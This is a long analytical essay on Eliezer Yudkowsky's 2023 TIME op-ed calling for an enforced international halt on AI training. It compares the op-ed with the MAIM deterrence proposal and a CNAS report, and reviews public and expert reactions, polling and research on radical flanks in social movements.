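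The proposals differ most in what the threat is meant to prevent: Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build a superintelligence until someone knew how to make it safe, while MAIM is meant to stop anyone from building one alone. If a country could prove that its system was safe and would obey its government perfectly, Yudkowsky's main reason for bombing it would disappear. Under MAIM it would still be an obvious target, because much of what other governments fear is an obedient superintelligence in one government's hands. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace, each watching the other, MAIM would be working as intended, but Yudkowsky would still expect the superintelligence they built to kill everyone.

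MAIM therefore needs less agreement about extinction than the op-ed did. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible can still sincerely threaten a strike. That helps with the credibility problem that Yudkowsky's coalition would have had. But a leader who fears only defeat has little reason to stop developing AI once he believes he can win.

### Where to draw the line

In April 2025, MIRI published *Refining MAIM*, a detailed response that opens with Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence and treats his op-ed and MAIM as attempts to solve the same problem. Both assume that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than people. The essay ran in a series whose authors speak for themselves, not for MIRI.

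The author checked MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence, drawing on the work of deterrence researcher Michael Mazarr. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. That state must also be credibly able and willing to carry out its threat. The rival must weigh harms against gains, and the threatened harm must be greater than what it would gain.

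The author considered the red line MAIM's biggest weakness. Fully automated AI research is about the last point at which anyone could react, and some people expect the final stage to go too fast for a response. It would also arrive gradually, as AI systems took over one research task after another, so a country could keep edging forward without ever doing anything that looked worth a war. Drawing the line at an earlier ability is also difficult. Even developers, who would know more than foreign spies, can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

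Inspections would help, but the author saw a circular problem. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to know whether the line has been crossed. It might have to threaten other assets instead, which the rival would probably treat as blackmail.

The author also doubted that sabotage would stop a project. If hackers corrupt a training run, developers can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the best-known case of cyber sabotage, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. A project that lost 11 percent of its chips would need roughly 12 percent more time for the same computation, or about six weeks on a year-long run. In the tabletop exercises the author knew of, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both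 continued at a slower pace. The author had not seen an exercise where cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

If an attack would delay a rival by only a few weeks, the threat of it won't deter a government that expects to dominate the world. The threatening state would then have to promise wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war. The author acknowledged that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter cautious leaders.

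An airstrike under the op-ed's plan would also only delay the target's training. But delay is more useful to a coalition that has stopped its own training and controls the chip supply, because the target can't easily replace what it lost and has nobody to race. If two rivals are both still building, a delay of a few weeks mostly changes who is ahead.

The author's remedy was to move the red line back to advanced chip factories or to the gathering of chips in data centers, and to prevent advanced AI altogether, even though this would delay some of its benefits. That is close to the op-ed's original trigger, a country "building a GPU cluster", and MIRI's draft treaty later that year also restricted large clusters. Any version of the policy probably faces a trade-off, because an early line is much easier to monitor but gives a state that strikes a weaker claim that the danger was imminent.

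### Strikes to keep from falling behind

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

Stokes mostly recommends undramatic steps for the government, such as tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing society for the technology's effects. But he also wants officials to run an exercise on when and how Washington would step in to keep China from building AGI. He wants them to prepare to copy or steal the technology in case China builds it first.

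The possible interventions range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. Stokes wants agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, which facilities they would hit and with what weapons. In the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers bombing more dangerous because it would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed, and planners would have to consider the risk of a general war. He asks for the option to be studied and prepared but does not call for a strike.

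Stokes's proposal differs from the op-ed more than their shared target suggests. He doesn't ask the United States to stop building AGI, and the copying recommendation implies that it would want the very technology it might bomb China for developing. His exercise is also about American intervention against China, not a mutual standoff like MAIM. His own analysis weakens the case for bombing China and risking war with a nuclear power. CNAS cautions that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that turning it into power might sometimes prove unworkable.

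William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, said that bombing Chinese data centers over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Wilkins scornfully summarized the idea as bombing the competition "to smithereens". No notable response from an AI safety writer is known.

By then, Iranian missiles and drones had already struck Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Iran was retaliating after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, and wasn't trying to stop anyone from training an AI.

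### What the critics of 2023 had objected to

Under the LessWrong announcement of MAIM, a commenter from the Washington policy world welcomed its inclusion of conventional strikes. National security officials had already said that physical attacks could be an acceptable response to some cyberattacks, and the commenter couldn't understand why AI policy people avoided the subject.

Another user pointed out that Yudkowsky's airstrike would hit a country for building something, before it had attacked anyone, so it was not retaliation. The same user thought the enforcement passage was broadly not very different from MAIM's escalation ladder, but that Yudkowsky could predictably have done better by writing for national security readers. The user thought he should have described intermediate steps, explained how countries would reach an agreement, track chips and detect cheating, and discussed the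 benefits the world would be giving up. The user added that officials rarely have time to judge an argument from first principles, so they needed concrete evidence or expert opinion.

This is a little unfair, since the op-ed did include international agreements and chip tracking. But Yudkowsky gave each only a line or so, and a skeptical official would have learned little about how they would work. Better framing would not have settled the user's other objection, which was that Yudkowsky was too confident of doom and that the strategic picture looked very different if the chance was 20 or even 50 percent.

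MAIM found institutional support from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which praised it as the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. Hendrycks runs the center, so this support is little evidence of what the rest of the field thought, but it does show that an AI safety organization was willing to promote a plan that included possible strikes on data centers. The MIRI essay also focused on monitoring and credibility, and did not discuss whether MAIM was a call for violence.

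Wording probably explains part of the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues put physical attacks near the end of a list, said they were probably unnecessary, and often wrote about what states would do. Predicting that China would bomb a data center isn't the same as calling for it. But they also had a former head of Google as a co-author and a specialist audience, and they were writing two years later, when many more officials took advanced AI seriously. Comparing the two documents can't show how much each factor mattered, particularly since they had different readers.

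Yudkowsky's reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Stokes had conventional credentials and was still ridiculed and accused of recklessness. The treaty setting doesn't explain much either. Critics had a good case against calling a strike on a non-signatory "enforcement", and MAIM avoids that label. But a country facing MAIM has consented to even less, so anyone whose real concern was consent should like MAIM no better than the op-ed.

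Some of the 2023 critics objected to the strikes themselves, or at least to strikes on countries that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Titotal, for example, argued against brinkmanship, and a more diplomatic op-ed would not have answered that objection. The argument applies at least as strongly to MAIM, because its two main targets both have nuclear weapons and neither has agreed to stop.

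## Whether saying it openly helped or harmed the cause

People who wished Yudkowsky had left airstrikes out of his TIME article feared that mentioning them would make everyone who worried about AI look unhinged, just as governments were beginning to listen. His supporters answered that the public had a right to know how much he was asking for.

### The case for candor

Yudkowsky explained in the op-ed why he spoke openly. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard that advanced AI might cause human extinction, they tended to reply that maybe nobody should build it. He found that saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry. He wrote that people who responded so sensibly deserved to hear how bad things were and what a remedy would take.

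One LessWrong commenter thought the field owed the public this openness. The commenter wrote that researchers had argued for years about whether AI would kill everyone, while many organizations deliberately avoided explaining the argument to outsiders, and added, "I think the world was deceived." Another user thought this overstated the secrecy. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about AI in the press in 2014, Bill Gates in 2015 and Henry Kissinger in 2018, and the Obama administration had cited MIRI's work in a 2016 report. Those warnings were mostly about the danger, though, and readers would have learned little from them about how much force a remedy might need.

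Yudkowsky added a more practical reason in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he answered people who had asked why he mentioned an airstrike at all. He said that governments never really enforce some treaties, and that they would have to enforce this one. He thought that if he had left the point out, the same critics would have dismissed him for not realizing that anybody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty". He also thought he had written the airstrike sentence quite carefully, despite TIME's one-day deadline.

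Yudkowsky was probably right that critics would have called an unenforced ban naive. Some called his proposal naive anyway, including a LessWrong commenter who objected that a bad actor would use the moratorium to overtake everyone who obeyed it, which is the problem the airstrike was supposed to solve. He had more success against the suspicion, raised by readers of the technology site Hacker News, that the people behind the pause letter were losing a race and wanted to slow down the leaders. A LessWrong user thought Yudkowsky had made it clearer that he wanted no such advantage.

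Others hoped he would widen the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider fit for public debate. One argued that if his proposal was the mildest policy he thought would work, he should refuse to soften it, because asking for small steps within the window would not widen it quickly. Another said that the journalist Ezra Klein seemed to be listening to Yudkowsky and making his position more palatable, and argued that if people like Klein were willing to do that, Yudkowsky could just say what he thought.

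Some of the praise came from outside Yudkowsky's camp. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee well known on Twitter, wrote "Genuinely appreciate the intellectual honesty" and expressed contempt for people who predicted almost certain doom but wouldn't say such things outright. The economist Tyler Cowen took this openness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent. Mowshowitz replied that if high intelligence means hiding your true beliefs, Cowen should consider what that implies about highly intelligent AIs.

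Another complaint was that Yudkowsky's frank claims were inaccurate. One commenter thought no existing argument was rigorous enough to support his unqualified statement that everyone would die if AI development went ahead. The commenter also objected to his describing "the insider conversation" as parents grieving over their daughter's first lost tooth because they doubted she would live to grow up. This was one insider talking with his partner, the commenter said, and his views were at the extreme end of the field. Another commenter, who had felt the same about their own daughter for two years, replied that the public still had no idea how seriously experts took the risk of extinction. They guessed that most of the people building AGI, weighted by their contribution, would put that risk above about 5 percent.

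Both commenters can be right. A 5 percent chance of extinction is alarming, and most TIME readers had probably never heard that experts thought the risk was that high. But a reader who concluded that insiders generally expected their children to die would have been misinformed. Yudkowsky was candid about his own forecast and the force his policy might need, but less careful to explain how unusual the forecast was. Readers needed to know that to judge whether the force was justified.

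### The case for leaving it out

"I expect this will just alienate people," one user wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. The user feared that the proposal would fail and the field would lose credibility because of it, and that researchers would then find it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world.

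A LessWrong commenter described the op-ed as an attempt to heave "a gigantic rock through the Overton window" and was vaguely annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams, whose jobs would probably get harder. But the commenter could see the logic, since someone who expects to lose by playing safe should try something less predictable. Another user thought Yudkowsky was trying the obvious strategy of telling people the truth after years of supposedly clever messaging had failed, and didn't consider that a gamble.

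Yudkowsky could accept the risk to the field's reputation more easily than his colleagues could. If an AI catastrophe is nearly certain, a damaged reputation makes very little difference. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and thinks patient work with AI companies might halve it, has much more to lose if those companies stop talking to safety researchers.

The most damaging report came from someone on LessWrong who had seen "pretty uniform praise" from the site's community and wanted to add another view. This person wrote that the prevailing response inside a leading AI lab was that Yudkowsky "came off as an unhinged lunatic". This is one person's account of what colleagues thought, and it doesn't name the lab or give the number of people. Roon's praise is also one person's reaction. Yudkowsky was already unpopular in the industry. Another commenter in the thread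 wrote that many machine learning researchers hated anything associated with him, partly because he had told them their life's work might kill everyone and partly because they thought his technical arguments were poor.

The op-ed would have alienated one AI developer on the Effective Altruism Forum even without the airstrike proposal. The developer was offended by Yudkowsky's claim that many researchers expected a catastrophe but carried on because they could not stop the race alone. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," the developer wrote, explaining that people in the field worked on AI because they expected it to do great good and did not believe Yudkowsky's forecast.

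Wil Perkins didn't want anyone to share the op-ed outside effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong, because newcomers might judge effective altruism by it. He also predicted that the message of doom would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or AI workers, which would discredit AI safety. A reply pointed out that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the article didn't mention effective altruism.

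Forum users downvoted Perkins's comment about sharing to minus 8. A LessWrong user noticed that people who thought Yudkowsky had handled the publicity badly were also being heavily downvoted there. More people may therefore have shared the worry than the surviving threads suggest.

A user who worked in global health considered how the piece might come across in poorer countries, whose governments would have to join a worldwide ban. Some people there already complained that AI risk distracted from the UN's development goals. They might think that rich countries, having benefited from AI first, were using extinction as an excuse to stop others from catching up, and threatening airstrikes if they tried. The user had also heard that some people said the piece read like something from a terrorist organization, but couldn't tell how much the sentences about nuclear escalation contributed to that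 impression. Losing support in these countries would do more harm than embarrassment in San Francisco, because the coalition might have to bomb countries that stayed out of the ban.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz separated the policy from the way Yudkowsky had presented it. He wrote that the policy was the only known sane proposal for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI. He was less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and saw other ways humanity might survive, so he would accept fewer sacrifices. He still wanted global limits on large training runs, and thought governments could probably enforce them without bombing anything.

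Even if he had fully shared the forecast, he would have written the op-ed differently. He would have asked for the same international ban but left out the two most-quoted sentences, accepting that this would make it less stark. He did not conclude that Yudkowsky had been wrong to include them. Boldness had helped to get a question asked at the White House, and he thought it hard to know, especially in advance, which bold statements were helping and which were only giving opponents something to attack.

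Yudkowsky can object, as he did in his reply about Orwell, that leaving out those sentences would have hidden what enforcing his policy could involve. But omitting something is not always deceptive. Campaigners for an ivory ban don't usually describe what happens to a smuggler who shoots at customs officers, and nobody feels tricked, because readers already know roughly how states enforce such laws. Readers had no such knowledge about a worldwide limit on computing, so a voter who backed the ban and only later learned that it might mean an airstrike on Russia would have had a fair complaint. Yudkowsky could have answered that complaint honestly, though less clearly, by writing that the treaty would need enforcement, if necessary by force, and leaving the airstrike and the nuclear exchange to a longer document.

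Mowshowitz was more critical of what Yudkowsky did next, which was to keep answering the extreme hypothetical questions people asked him on Twitter. Yudkowsky joked that he would lose all his magic powers if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. Mowshowitz compared Yudkowsky's position to that of a company whose users try every possible prompt to make its chatbot say something awful, and doubted that any human would look good under such treatment. He thought at least two of the answers were both wrong and unwise, and that others were right but should have stayed off the internet. He argued that some of the questions served mainly to produce damaging quotations, and said he would often have ignored them. He declined to repeat the worst answers in his own post.

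That criticism is hard to answer. A writer who proposes a policy should tell readers what harm it is likely to do, but he doesn't have to estimate the deaths in a scenario that strangers have just invented. Yudkowsky's deleted tweet about survivors probably did more than the op-ed to persuade people that he was relaxed about nuclear war. Mowshowitz still admired his openness and thought the world would be better if more people were a little more open.

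### The headlines and the White House

TIME had illustrated the op-ed with an animation of yellow circuits forming a mushroom cloud, so readers may well have been thinking of nuclear war before they reached the text. VICE's article went further than its headline about nuclear war, calling Yudkowsky willing to kill potentially billions of people "to prevent The Terminator from happening". It dismissed present-day AI as a "stochastic parrot", a system that imitates language without understanding it, and turned to existing harms, such as police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. The article quoted the enforcement passage accurately and at length, and used it to argue that the whole fear was a fantasy, as Yudkowsky's worried colleagues had predicted.

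Futurism treated him more kindly. Its article's web address included the words "bomb datacenters", but the text quoted him correctly and ended by suggesting that his take "may be worth a listen". The trade publication DatacenterDynamics used his actual words in its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, and summarized them as a belief that "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers".

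In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky still complains that opponents invented a quotation in which he called for "bombing datacenters". When he challenges them, they protest that he pretty much said it, and he answers that the change must be important if they think it worth lying about. He had thought that his actual wording, even out of context, could only mean states protecting a ban that already worked, not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one data center while all the others kept running.

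He is right that the quotation is false, and the slogan leaves out all the proposal's conditions. But an airstrike on a data center is a bombing, so a critic who paraphrases him that way, without quotation marks, is being careless or unfair, not lying. A short summary could still be accurate, as DatacenterDynamics showed by keeping the words "prepared" and "rogue" in its own. Still, anyone who proposes an airstrike in a national magazine should expect most people to see a shortened version.

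The op-ed came up at the White House the day after publication. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the pause letter's signatories wanted. He then told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" She replied that a comprehensive process was under way and referred him to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October.

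Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* covered the exchange as comedy, while Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported Yudkowsky's call for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. His supporters were delighted that the question had been asked, but the laughter dismayed them. It reminded several of them of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts don't take an approaching comet seriously.

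Doocy's question is the best evidence that the op-ed got attention at the top of government, but it is poor evidence that the enforcement passage helped. He quoted the forecast and the call for an indefinite pause, and did not mention airstrikes or nuclear war. An op-ed that left those out could have prompted the same question. Five days later the White House announced that President Biden would hold a meeting on the risks and opportunities of AI. Nothing connects the meeting with Yudkowsky, and the administration had plenty of other reasons to hold one after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter.

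### Four friends and several polls

One forum user sent the op-ed to four "very smart/reasonable" friends to see how ordinary readers would react. None of them worked on AI, had any connection with effective altruism or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts seriously and favored slowing development drastically until the right safety measures were in place. The second wanted safeguards and found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, but thought the article was overwrought and its argument had missing links.

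Other users were grateful, because hardly anyone else had asked a normal person. The user who ran the test acknowledged that the four people were not representative of TIME's readers. A friend had also sent them the article, which is a gentler introduction than a hostile headline. And they read the whole article, so their reactions can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the airstrike proposal. The test does count against the strongest version of the worry, that any sensible outsider would recoil.

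The polls have a similar limitation. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI. It found that 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, while 69 percent supported a six-month pause and 13 percent opposed it. Critics suspected that the earlier questions had primed people, so YouGov asked another 1,000 people the questions in a different order. Concern was again 46 percent, and support for a pause was between 57 and 61 percent, depending on the wording. Support was 60 percent even when the question included the argument that the letter overstated the risks.

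When YouGov (2023) repeated the question about extinction in November, 43 percent were concerned, a small change from the earlier poll. AI Impacts reviewed American polls from that year and found that supporters of a pause consistently outnumbered opponents. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked about a "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research and found 49 percent for it and 25 percent against.

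So the public did not turn against slowing AI down in the months after the op-ed. But the polls can't show whether Yudkowsky helped or hurt, because they started after he published and most respondents had probably never heard of him. YouGov also didn't ask about airstrikes. A LessWrong commenter thought that "even Eliezer's proposal might win easily" if it came to a vote, but support for a six-month pause is very weak evidence for that. In YouGov's second poll, 66 percent of people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 20 points more than were concerned about AI doing so. A politician who backed a policy that accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent training runs could expect many of them to object.

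There is some direct evidence that comparing AI to nuclear war puts people off. At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled Americans about it. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that several of those who disagreed objected to the comparison, one of them writing that AI was "not nuclear war bad". The researchers pointed out that such people might still support action on AI. The statement put the two dangers side by side, whereas Yudkowsky had ranked AI above nuclear war.

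Later researchers found that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, describes a trial in March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test on 1,063 people in which existential risk was again the weakest theme and jobs and children were the strongest. Yudkowsky had written about his partner's fear for their daughter Nina, and a LessWrong commenter praised him for it, observing that appeals about children have a good record of producing legislation. Both studies tested the extinction forecast, which Yudkowsky's case depended on, but didn't measure the effect of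 adding a call for airstrikes.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Even if Yudkowsky put people off, he might have helped the rest of the field by making its requests look modest. Sociologists call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether a radical flank helps or hurts the moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about an activist group whose goals and methods the researchers varied, then about a moderate group described the same way to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or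 blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

People who had read about the extreme methods supported the moderate group slightly more, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. The moderate group looked less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Extreme goals did not increase support in this way. In the animal rights experiment, participants who read about a group with radical goals identified somewhat more with the moderates but hardly changed their support for them. The radical group's own average support was 4.46 when its goals were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical, a bigger drop than extreme methods caused.

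Yudkowsky used a conventional method, an op-ed in TIME, to argue for an extreme goal, which included the use of force by states. If the results carry over to AI, his bluntness should have reduced support for MIRI and had very little effect on support for moderates. That is a big assumption, because readers who took the enforcement passage as a call for violence might have reacted as people did to the violent activists, and nobody has run the experiment with AI safety groups.

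The effect may not be reliable even for methods. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed 8,001 French people one of several climate protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies, and the moderate group gained nothing. Results from a smaller pair of studies in Australia and Britain fell in between. According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruptive protest turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it harmed the wider cause. All three teams found that people dislike the radicals, but they disagree about the effect on the rest of the movement.

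People in AI safety have argued about this mostly by analogy. A PauseAI volunteer called the combination of radicals and moderates a "pincer movement", in which radicals make an audience easier for moderates to persuade. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, by contrast, warns that moderates can make a reckless project look responsible. It imagines a treasure hunt in a collapsing cave, where a big rock falls and the party might have turned back, but the moderates persuade the reckless explorers to put on helmets instead.

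When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, one LessWrong user reviewed the conditions that are supposed to make a radical flank useful and judged them "a wash" overall. The most worrying was polarization. Strong opponents can use a movement's radicals to discredit everyone else in it, and the user thought that people on Twitter and in parts of the Trump administration were already happy to do this with "radical doomers". Simpson and colleagues had raised the same possibility, but their participants read about the radical and moderate groups minutes apart, and no opponent told them that the two were the same people.

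### What followed

The forum user who expected the op-ed to alienate people was thinking partly of AI companies. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. The one-sentence statement committed them to nothing, and they might have signed it more readily if Yudkowsky had kept quiet, but they evidently didn't think the subject had become too disreputable to discuss publicly. That November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries including the United States and China endorsed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Even if other researchers' jobs did get harder in 2023, governments still took up their subject.

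The damage to Yudkowsky himself is easier to see. Three years later, opponents were still citing his call for airstrikes to avoid his argument about extinction, and some were calling it a disguised incitement to violence. Perkins's prediction of attacks on people who work in AI came true when Altman's home was firebombed, though little connects that attack with the enforcement passage. Yudkowsky still kept an audience. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists the book he wrote with Soares as a New York Times bestseller.

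He has had less success in persuading the public to want a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found that American voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative. A moderate hoping to benefit from a radical flank would want roughly this result, but we would also expect it if most people simply like compromises.

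Some politicians do listen to him. Yudkowsky writes that people proposing a national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, and he objected that it would do nothing about data centers abroad. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations. He was amazed that his words had plausibly had any effect. This is his own account, and they may have consulted him despite the op-ed rather than because of it. But the fact that they asked him is hard to reconcile with the prediction that he would lose his credibility by saying what he wanted.

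## How far reactions followed strategic camps

Two days after the op-ed, Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, commented under jacquesthibs's link post that people worried about AI could either speed up alignment research and stay friendly with the big AI companies, or get governments to slow AI worldwide, even if that angered the companies. He thought the op-ed helped the second strategy. If the two strategies conflict, the one a person favored should have predicted their reaction to the enforcement passage.

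Reactions only partly followed strategic camps. People's strategies were a fair guide to whether they wanted anyone to slow down, but not to whether they thought a slowdown would need force.

### The camps

Supporters of an international halt want governments everywhere to stop the training of the most powerful models until somebody knows how to make them safe, which could take decades. MIRI has been the best-known organization in this camp since 2023, and PauseAI lobbies for a treaty to impose such a halt. Supporters of a conditional pause want training to stop only until a set condition is met, such as the passing of a fixed number of months or the creation of a regulator. The pause letter called for a pause of this kind.

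People who work with or inside AI companies try to make the systems safer as the companies build them, which requires the companies' trust. Some other researchers take AI risk seriously but oppose a pause because they think alignment is going well enough that pausing would do more harm than good. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued this in 2023. People can move between camps or belong to two at once. The Center for AI Safety is hard to place in any one camp because it does technical research and also campaigns for policy.

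"Pause" also meant several things. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on whether to pause AI, and Scott Alexander sorted the proposals afterwards. All the participants thought AI was dangerous. None would defend a simple six-month pause, although several had signed the letter asking for one. They expected chips to keep improving during the six months, so companies would make one big jump at the end instead of many small steps. They also expected the most careful companies to lose ground to the others.

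Some preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause, which would start shortly before AI becomes dangerous and last only as long as the leader's head start. He wrote that if China were two years behind, the pause should last 1.9999 years. David Manheim proposed a regulatory pause, lasting until governments set up an agency to test new models much as the US Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. Yudkowsky wanted the last option, a total stop.

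These proposals need very different amounts of force. A single leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone. Under a regulatory pause, governments would restrict the supply of chips to countries that refused to cooperate. Alexander thought a total stop would need either a "diplomatic miracle" or coercion, since unfriendly countries would eventually make good enough chips themselves. He added that coercion didn't have to mean immediate war, because Israel had found "creative" ways to slow Iran's nuclear program, but that great powers that tried this on each other would risk a wider conflict. Someone could therefore sincerely support a pause in 2023 without having to decide whether to support airstrikes.

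### Where organizations stood on force

MIRI endorsed the use of force. The day after the op-ed appeared, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, called its policy "a good one that makes a lot of sense", and the institute later included military action in its draft treaties.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter did not address what to do about a country that refused to pause, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement took no position on any policy. Both texts were written to attract signatures from people who disagreed about much else, so the lack of any mention of airstrikes is weak evidence of what either organization thought. The Center for AI Safety later came closer to the subject when its director co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

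Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, told Alexander that he had relied too much on opponents' distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one. She and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, in which alignment research might succeed or regulation might take hold, or "during which we don't die" if alignment proved impossible. That is close to Yudkowsky's goal. PauseAI's rejection of violence applies to its own activists and does not settle what a government should do about a data center abroad. An organization that asks for a treaty will need some answer to that question, but it can reasonably leave it to the diplomats who would write the treaty.

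At the AI companies, individuals spoke for themselves. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI to work on the foundations of AI safety, stressed that he was doing so in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He wrote that outsiders might be surprised by the range of opinion at OpenAI, and by how many people there had discussed slowing down or even "forcefully advocated" it. He didn't report anyone's view on bombing a foreign data center, which goes further than wanting one's own company to slow down.

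jacquesthibs collected 19 tweets critical of the op-ed, one of them from the account of Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful AI projects. An inspectorate raises the same difficulty about countries that keep inspectors out, and they did not say what should happen then.

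There is even less evidence of how safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind reacted. A forum user called Linch reported often talking to people at places like OpenAI and DeepMind who put p(doom) between 0.1 and 10 percent, and did not recall anyone working on AGI who put it above 50 percent. Few people with such estimates would probably have accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop one training run, but Linch was describing private conversations about how dangerous AI is, not about how to respond.

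Among opponents of pausing, Belrose was the most explicit. She expected that under a pause, labs would secretly rent computing power abroad, the least careful researchers would work for countries outside the agreement, and safety research would slow down while it waited for official approval. She also expected hostility between the countries that paused and those that didn't, with the pausing countries tempted to go to war before the others got too far ahead. She quoted the enforcement passage to illustrate that temptation.

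Pope mainly feared that AI would concentrate power in dictators or corporations. He supported rules that limited such uses or helped small labs catch up, and opposed rules that left AI to a few supposedly safer companies. He was arguing about regulation in general, but a coalition with a monopoly on large clusters and the right to bomb anyone else's would be an extreme case of what he opposed.

| Camp | What its strategy would predict | What its members said |
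|---|---|---|
| International halt | Support for force against a country that refuses | Bensinger endorsed the policy and MIRI drafted a treaty that allows military action. Greg_Colbourn wanted everything shut down but hoped diplomacy would make airstrikes unnecessary. |
| Conditional pause | Reliance on chip controls and diplomacy, and distance from airstrikes | The pause letter left out countries that refuse. Alexander thought coercion might be needed for a total stop and warned that it could lead to a wider conflict. |
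| Work with or inside AI companies | Distancing, to keep the companies' trust | jacquesthibs feared the op-ed would alienate allies. Aaronson found Yudkowsky's position consistent but did not share it. Roon praised his honesty. |
| Opposition to pausing | Explicit rejection | Belrose quoted the passage as a warning of where a pause could lead. Pope objected to concentrating control of AI. |

The predictions are most accurate for opponents of pausing and least accurate for people close to the companies, some of whom were among the op-ed's more sympathetic readers.

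### Cases that do not fit

Aaronson had more patience with the op-ed than with the pause letter. He asked the letter's signatories whether their reasoning would have stopped the printing press, why they had chosen six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been mocking GPT as a "stochastic parrot" until the week before. He thought Yudkowsky could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky could say that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to people what people are to orangutans, and that six months is far too short but better than nothing. He could say that it will be safe to resume when researchers understand their systems well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad, and that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive.

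Aaronson still rejected the conclusion, because he saw too many gaps in the story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with the death of his children. He summarized the airstrikes and the ranking of AI risk above nuclear war accurately but didn't dwell on them. He allowed that advanced AI might one day need the same kinds of safeguards as nuclear weapons, and that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough for him to support a pause. He worked at an AI company and doubted the forecast, yet he found the most extreme proposal on offer the most coherent. His post is easily mistaken for an endorsement because it praises an argument whose premises he didn't accept.

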